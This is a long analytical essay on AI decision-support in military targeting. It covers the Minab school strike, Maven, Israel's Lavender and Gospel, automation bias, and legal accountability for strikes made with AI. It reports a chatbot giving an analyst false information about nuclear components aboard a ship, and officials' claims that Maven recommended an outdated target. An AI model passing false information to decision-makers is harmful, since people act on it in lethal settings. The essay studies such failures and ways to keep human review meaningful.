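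In mid-October the Pentagon said its investigation was still under way. Sources told Bloomberg that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Bloomberg, carried by The Straits Times). Most of what the public knows about AI's role therefore comes from unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside the government can check.

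The school had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*, an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, yet nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s, relies heavily on manual input and is years overdue for replacement.

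*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, makes the strongest claim about AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon review said that staff had entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some users had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it was unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

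If the officials are right, this was automation bias by omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. But the outdated record existed without Maven, and similar mistakes happened long before AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA's director told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such an error listed the embassy at the wrong location.

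Former officials said in March that "Humans — not AI" were to blame for Minab, according to a Semafor article cited by Military Times. That claim and the later account could both be true, because some people could have left an error in the record and others could have assumed that the software would catch it.

| Claim about Minab | Basis | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | UN mission, news investigations and officials' accounts of the preliminary US inquiry | Strongly, although the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
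| The target database still listed the site as military | Officials' accounts, consistent with dated satellite images | Strongly |
| Maven recommended the site for the first day | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg | Plausible, with no published records |
| Users relied on Maven to catch old data | The same officials | Plausible, but nobody has said how many users or whether they handled this target |
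| Claude selected this target | No named witness or published record | Unsupported |

The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show what part the model played in selecting any one of them. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Much of the coverage also appears to come from the same Bloomberg reporting, so agreement among those articles is not independent confirmation.

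The officials also described pressures unrelated to anyone's trust in software. The government wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and the pace left less time for confirmation. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on such a team reviewed the site before the strike. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes per target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours. The former team could have done that in just over six working days, which is feasible when the attacker chooses the date of the attack. One person would have needed about three months.

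Torpey reports that during the same war, a chatbot gave a special operations analyst false information that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. This error is simpler to interpret than the one at Minab because the chatbot generated the false information itself. The accounts of Minab suggest that an AI system passed on a false record that people had failed to correct.

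### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known accounts of Israel's AI systems in Gaza are the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigations in +972 Magazine and Local Call, published in November 2023 and April 2024. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, another, Lavender, rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them.

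Officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said that the army had approved this use of the list after finding that about 90 per cent of a sample of several hundred names were correct. The army also decided how high a rating made someone a target. When it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to include police and civil defence workers. The officers also said that commanders set the number of civilian deaths they would accept, at one stage 15 or 20 for a junior militant.

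The Israel Defense Forces disputed this, saying that they did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. They said that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and did not produce a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a person took part before a strike but disagree about what that person did.

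The threshold for listing a name could matter more than the attention of the officer who checks it. Suppose a list has 20,000 names, of which 10 per cent are wrong. The army lowers the threshold and adds 10,000 weaker matches, of which 30 per cent are wrong. The number of errors rises from 2,000 to 5,000, and the error rate rises from 10 to 17 per cent. A 20-second check that each target is male would remove hardly any of these errors unless the software had mistakenly marked women.

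Less is public about how long analysts spent on the Gospel's recommendations. One of Abraham's sources described working quickly through a checklist and being judged by the number of targets produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the system had generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, compared with 50 a year in Gaza previously.

Kochavi's figures are an official boast about output and do not measure accuracy. Abraham's sources had direct experience of the work, and their accounts support one another. But they are a few people who chose to talk, and their description of a 20-second review may not apply to every unit or every month of the war. The army has not published its logs, which could settle much of this.

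### A biased officer or an order to hurry

An intelligence officer may approve a recommendation in 20 seconds because the machine has usually been right, or because a commander wants 50 approvals in the next 20 minutes. The record would look identical in both cases, but only the first is automation bias, and only the first would improve much with training.

Suppose a list of 1,000 recommendations contains 100 errors. A 20-second check catches 10 per cent of them and a ten-minute check catches 60 per cent. Checking the whole list would take about five and a half hours with the short check and miss 90 errors, compared with 167 hours and 40 missed errors with the long one. Training officers to be more sceptical would not give them time for the longer check. The commander would have to accept fewer targets or assign more people.

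An organisation may also knowingly accept a rate of error. If Abraham's sources are right, Israeli commanders allowed wider use of Lavender knowing that roughly one name in ten on its list was wrong. An officer who followed the list would then have been carrying out a policy. People may find that policy indefensible, but the officer's psychology would not explain it.

Orders to rely on a machine can be sensible. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls when a catapult launches an F/A-18, because the aircraft's computer is safer than manual correction. Catapult launches are much alike, and the Navy sees within seconds whether each one worked. Targeting lacks both advantages, because the target may be unlike any earlier one and a staff may never learn that it struck the wrong building.

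Kahn concludes that putting a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing made a similar point. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said that "Humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot. Every case in this section could be consistent with that promise, including those where the human had little time or information.

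### AI in headquarters and the case for smaller staffs

By May 2026 the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users, who had used it to deploy over 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Stanley also reports that the platform had trained more than 30,000 personnel, about one user in 40 if all of them were users. The Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT in August for work such as planning and logistics.

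Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June, is closer to a commander's decisions. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options within seconds, while people select the targets. AI has reached headquarters quickly through these programmes, but counts of users and agents do not measure whether anyone plans better.

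The essay argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely spare the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. A smaller headquarters emits fewer radio signals, moves more easily and is harder for drones to find. It also has less internal coordination to do, because six staff sections have 15 pairs that may need to reconcile their work, while 12 have 66.

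Cutting staff also removes spare officers. Suppose a headquarters needs five specialties, and each officer has an independent 20 per cent chance of being unavailable on a given night. The chance that at least one specialty has nobody available is about 4 per cent with three officers in each specialty, and 67 per cent with one. Dispersal offsets part of this risk, because a single missile could kill all three intelligence officers in a large headquarters.

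War on the Rocks identifies two further dangers: officers may trust polished output they cannot easily check, and they may forget how to plan without it. An enemy could also feed the system decoys and false signals. The essay recommends keeping experienced officers to question the system's output, but those officers gained their experience partly by writing the routine estimates that AI would take over. An army that cuts junior posts now may in ten years have too few people who can spot a bad estimate.

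The essay sensibly proposes testing these ideas in one real headquarters before changing others, since the 20-person cell is a poor guide and the Air Force's planning sprints used carefully prepared data. A useful pilot would cut the network, remove a section chief without warning and supply false reports, because a smaller staff might perform as well as a larger one until one of those things happened.

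### What combat records leave out

None of these cases has a comparison group. The Iran campaign can't be compared with the same campaign fought without Maven, and a slower campaign would have struck different targets under different conditions. The number of mistakes also has to be compared with the number of targets struck. Suppose an old process makes four mistakes per 1,000 targets and strikes 1,000, while a new one makes two per 1,000 and strikes 10,000. The new process has half the error rate but makes 20 mistakes instead of four, so critics and supporters could both quote true figures.

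The cases that reach the public are also unusual, because a destroyed school leads to inquiries and interviews, while an analyst who notices a wrong label and removes it rarely makes the news. Officials skew the record in the other direction by announcing successes without releasing the data. Nobody knows how large either distortion is, so readers can't assume that they cancel out.

Classification makes it even harder to identify a bias. The reviewers who left the military label on the Minab school may have anchored on the old entry. They may equally have looked at old pictures, or noticed the change and had no way to correct the database. To establish which happened, investigators would need to know what each person saw and when, and what they concluded before and after seeing the machine's recommendation.

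Armed forces could learn more from their existing records. An independent team could re-examine a random sample of approved targets, including those that caused no complaint, without knowing which ones the software had recommended. If the team checked 300 targets and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1 per cent. Repeating the check on targets from before Maven would show whether the rate had changed, although differences between the wars would make the comparison less reliable.

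## Who answers for a decision made with AI

A commander who approves a machine's recommendation has legally made the decision. A court-martial cannot try software, so after a mistaken strike like the one at Minab, investigators have to look for people who should have known better. A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if none of its soldiers committed a crime, and an army can dismiss an officer for carelessness that no court would punish. But much of the argument about AI and responsibility concerns criminal guilt, which is harder to prove.

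### What a commander has to know

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. The rule of proportionality also requires them to call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". These duties apply to the staff as well as the commander. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, notes that the article's general duty of care also covers troop movements, so it would apply to a plan to send a column through a crowded village.

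Verification is a duty of effort and does not require certainty. As Quéguiner explains, an army need not own the most advanced sensors, but it must use the best means reasonably available, seek more information when in doubt, and check again if time has passed since it made the plan. Bombing on mere suspicion breaches this duty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticise treating the required certainty as a fixed threshold. On their view, "92 per cent" on a screen might be enough to attack a bunker in an empty field, but not a building beside a market when a drone could take another look within 20 minutes.

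Proportionality has no formula. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains that the test is what a trained and competent commander would decide in good faith with the information available at the time. Dorsey worries that a software estimate of civilian deaths will anchor this judgment. Some armies also let officers approve a strike without asking a higher headquarters if the expected number of civilian deaths is below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 10 and the software estimates 4 deaths. New reports of families sheltering nearby should raise the estimate to 12, but the commander, anchored on 4, raises it only to 8. The strike then goes ahead without the required review by a higher headquarters.

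Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if an army deliberately shortens the time for checking targets, it can't use the lack of time to justify skipping precautions.

Command responsibility, a separate doctrine, makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. According to *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the superior must have had real power over the subordinates and failed to take reasonable steps. The required knowledge varies by treaty. Under Protocol I, it is enough that commanders had information that should have led them to conclude that subordinates were committing or going to commit a crime. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, extends liability to military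 commanders who "should have known" about the crimes, so they can't protect themselves by not asking questions.

Every version of the doctrine of command responsibility requires a crime by someone under the commander's control. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so if an analyst honestly mistakes a shelter for an ammunition store, there is usually no crime that the commander should have prevented.

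### A warehouse near the bridge

On the night before the brigade seizes the bridge, its planning software recommends shelling a warehouse on the far bank. It labels the building an ammunition store, with 92 per cent confidence. A patrol saw ammunition there eight months ago, but the enemy has since moved it, and 30 displaced people now sleep inside.

The developer sensibly trained the model to give old reports less weight, but never tested it with wrong dates. The integrator, who connected the software to the brigade's records, used a program that stamped every old report with the date of transfer, so the patrol's sighting appears to be three days old. Comparing a dozen copied records with the originals would have exposed the fault.

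In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue that people tend to blame failures on bad design or user error and overlook integrators. In their 1943 example, the Japanese navy trusted its ciphers so much that it transmitted the full escort itinerary for Admiral Yamamoto's flight. American codebreakers read the message, and fighters shot down his plane. Müller and colleagues think better integration would have taught users to transmit as little as possible.

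The brigade's analyst has 40 recommendations to check before midnight. The patrol's original report would show the true date, but nothing on the screen prompts the analyst to open it. The planner puts the warehouse on the target list because ammunition so close to the bridge would threaten the crossing. A drone is available and could photograph the building in 20 minutes, but the planner does not ask for it. The legal adviser rightly asks when anyone last saw ammunition there, but is given the wrong date. The commander sees a slide with a label, a recent date and the adviser's approval, but could still send the drone. Its photographs would show cooking fires and washing, which are signs that people live there.

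Four people in the headquarters approved the target, but they all relied on the same false date, so the extra approvals added little protection.

Quéguiner writes that a chain of decisions has as many levels of liability as links. The intelligence service answers for unreliable information, and the decision-makers answer for wrong choices they make from reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. The warehouse case fits neither description well, because the patrol's report was accurate and the error came from the transfer. The unused drone is the best evidence that the brigade failed in its duty to verify. Convicting anyone of a war crime would be much harder, because everyone believed they were attacking ammunition.

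### Whether AI leaves a gap

Philosophers and lawyers call it a responsibility gap when a machine contributes to harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that the difficulty lies in distributed agency, meaning that the capacity to choose and act arises from the interaction between people and machines and does not belong wholly to either. The planner chose the warehouse, but from a list that the software had already narrowed. International law, however, is designed to hold people responsible. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, also argue that such systems do more than assist. In their view, the software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which could leave people little part in decisions that matter legally.

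Others reply that honest human mistakes also go unpunished. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a version of this argument, comparing mistakes made with autonomous weapons to human ones. He expects the weapons to be more accurate because they lack human biases and emotions. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) answers him, defending the view that such weapons make it hard to hold anyone criminally responsible. Existing law is easier to apply to decision support than to these weapons, because a person approved the attack and investigators can ask what that person checked.

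The two sides may also be measuring different things. Suppose an old process hits 20 wrong targets in 1,000 strikes, ten of them through negligence, and a new one hits eight, one of them through negligence. The gap widens as a share of mistakes, because nobody is to blame for 88 per cent of them instead of 50, but the number of such mistakes falls from ten to seven and fewer people die overall. A more reliable system also makes it more reasonable to trust its recommendations, so the officers who approve its remaining errors are harder to blame.

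*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that courts can close the gap by adapting existing doctrine. Courts would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate" that commanders must test, monitor and correct, and would count developers and procurement officers as commanders if they shaped what the system does. This would give everyone in the chain a reason to be careful, but it fits the doctrine poorly. Software can't form the intent that most war crimes require. Courts also test for command by asking whether a person had the power to prevent or punish what soldiers do, and developers usually lack that power. A programmer could also be convicted for carelessness while the officer who launched the strike went free for lack of intent.

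In late 2023 an AI tool helped Israel locate a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, and the strike on him killed more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy say the case shows how AI complicates accountability. But by their account, officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. If so, the people who decided knew about the danger, and the software has little bearing on who is to blame.

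A third concern is the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame for faults that others built into the system. In the warehouse case, the analyst's name is on the first approval, while the integrator may have left months ago. The analyst failed to open the original report, but most competent analysts might have done the same with 40 recommendations to check before midnight. The law of precautions can apply to the commander's failure to use the drone. Probably no one can be held criminally liable, and without good records, the person disciplined may well be the one least able to prevent the error.

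### What states have agreed

The clearest international commitment on automation bias is still the training provision in the 2023 Political Declaration. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* records that the declaration also calls for AI use within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The declaration's scope is broad enough to include a planning assistant. But MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* reports that the US State Department calls the provisions "non-legally binding guidelines", so a state that ignores them breaks no law.

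The UN talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A planning assistant does not engage targets, so it falls outside that description even if its advice leads directly to a strike.

In 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, including a set of elements for a possible agreement (United Nations, 2026). The elements leave open whether that agreement would be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counts more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. A review conference in November 2026 was to decide whether to start negotiations. Le Poidevin reported that the group's chair had told Reuters in March that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement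 would realistically be missed.

The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have covered a wider range of systems. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a session at the first summit where Neil Davison of the Red Cross warned against reducing people to a "rubber stamp" and asked whether the need for human judgment sets a legal speed limit on military decisions. About 60 states supported the text of the 2024 summit, under which responsibility can never pass to a machine. Only about a third of the countries at the 2026 summit in Spain backed its final text, and the United States and China did not.

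| Text | Legally binding? | Covers a planning assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, article 57 | Yes, for its parties; much of it also binds other states as custom | Yes, through the people who plan or decide on attacks |
| Rome Statute, article 28 | Yes, where the Court has jurisdiction | Only if people under the commander commit crimes |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes |
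| UN expert group's elements (2026) | No | No |
| REAIM summit texts | No | Yes |
| NATO's principles (2021) | No | Yes |
| US directive on autonomous weapons (updated 2023) | Only inside the Pentagon | No |

NATO's six principles include responsibility, traceability and "bias mitigation", which concerns bias in AI applications and their data, not in the officers who use them. Müller and colleagues add that the summary of NATO's 2021 strategy constantly refers to developing and using AI but mentions integration only when discussing interoperability. An ally could follow the summary closely without assigning anyone to check the dates in the brigade's records.

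The binding treaties date from 1977 and 1998 and do not mention automation bias. They may still be more useful against it than the newer texts, because an officer who approves targets without looking at them is probably not doing everything feasible to verify them.

### Records, reasons and refusal

A log of approvals would show only that the analyst approved the warehouse. A more useful log would also keep the original reports with their dates, the software version, what the analyst's screen displayed and how long it was open. Investigators could then see that the false date was there before the analyst began. Scharf and Bazzy want investigators to trace a system's internal reasoning, but for many models that record would be hard to interpret. It is easier to establish what the software received and displayed, and that would have been enough to explain this error.

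Officers can also record their reasons. An entry that says only "checked" is of little value, but "ammunition seen on 3 March, no drone flight since" would have shown the commander what was missing. If the analyst spent two minutes writing reasons for each of 40 recommendations, the work would take 80 minutes, so a headquarters could require written reasons for every proposed attack and every rejected recommendation, but not for routine changes to the fuel plan.

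The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit that Bode and colleagues developed with 49 specialists. It covers nine stages of an AI system's life, from before development to review and retirement, and recommends constant feedback between people at different stages. An analyst who notices hundreds of reports with the same date would then have someone to tell. The toolkit is based on the participants' experience, and nobody has yet shown that its practices reduce errors.

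Reviews after an operation work better if people tell the truth in them. Civil aviation separates accident investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents, from proceedings that assign blame. An army could review faulty recommendations the same way, though it would still need a separate criminal inquiry if the evidence pointed to a crime.

Staff also need the authority to refuse. According to the ICRC guide, subordinates may not escape liability by pleading superior orders if they should have disobeyed, so they already have a legal duty to refuse some orders. An analyst may still fear blame for the delay that a refusal causes, so the commander could announce beforehand that any analyst may hold a target for a 20-minute drone check without asking permission. At the REAIM session, Jurriaan van Diggelen suggested that software show the pros and cons of several actions, which would also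 give officers something specific to question.

### How being accountable changes judgment

People sometimes judge better when they expect to justify their judgment. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave participants evidence from a criminal case in different orders. Participants who did not expect to explain their verdicts gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, and so did those who learned only after reading that they would have to justify their views. Participants who were told before reading did not show this bias. An inquiry after a failed operation can't change how a staff has already read its reports, so officers need to know in advance that someone will question their reasoning.

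Accountability can also reduce automation bias. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both commission and omission. Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a review of 74 studies of automation bias, which lists emphasising users' accountability among the measures that reduce it.

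The evidence for experienced people is weaker. In a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may simply feel more responsible, so this doesn't show that an army could produce the same behaviour with a new rule.

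In experiments published in 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people made better judgments when they had to explain how they reached them than when they were accountable only for the results. Judging by results also rewards luck. If the software is good, an officer who never opens an original report will be right most of the time, while one who checks everything properly will still sometimes be wrong.

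Accountability can make some biases worse. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account. An intelligence section with 300 reports, most of them neutral, could make the same mistake. In other experiments by Tetlock and colleagues, people who knew their audience's opinion tended to move towards it, and people who had already committed themselves to a position tended to defend it. A staff that has to justify its estimate to a chief of staff who expects an attack in the north may therefore become more biased.

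These results favour a reviewer from outside the chain of command, whose opinion the staff doesn't know and who asks how they reached their estimate. A staff college could test this in the trial of order effects described earlier by telling some of the sections without AI, at the start, that such a reviewer would question them. If their order effect shrank as much as in the sections with the assistant, the college could reduce the effect with one officer's time and no software.
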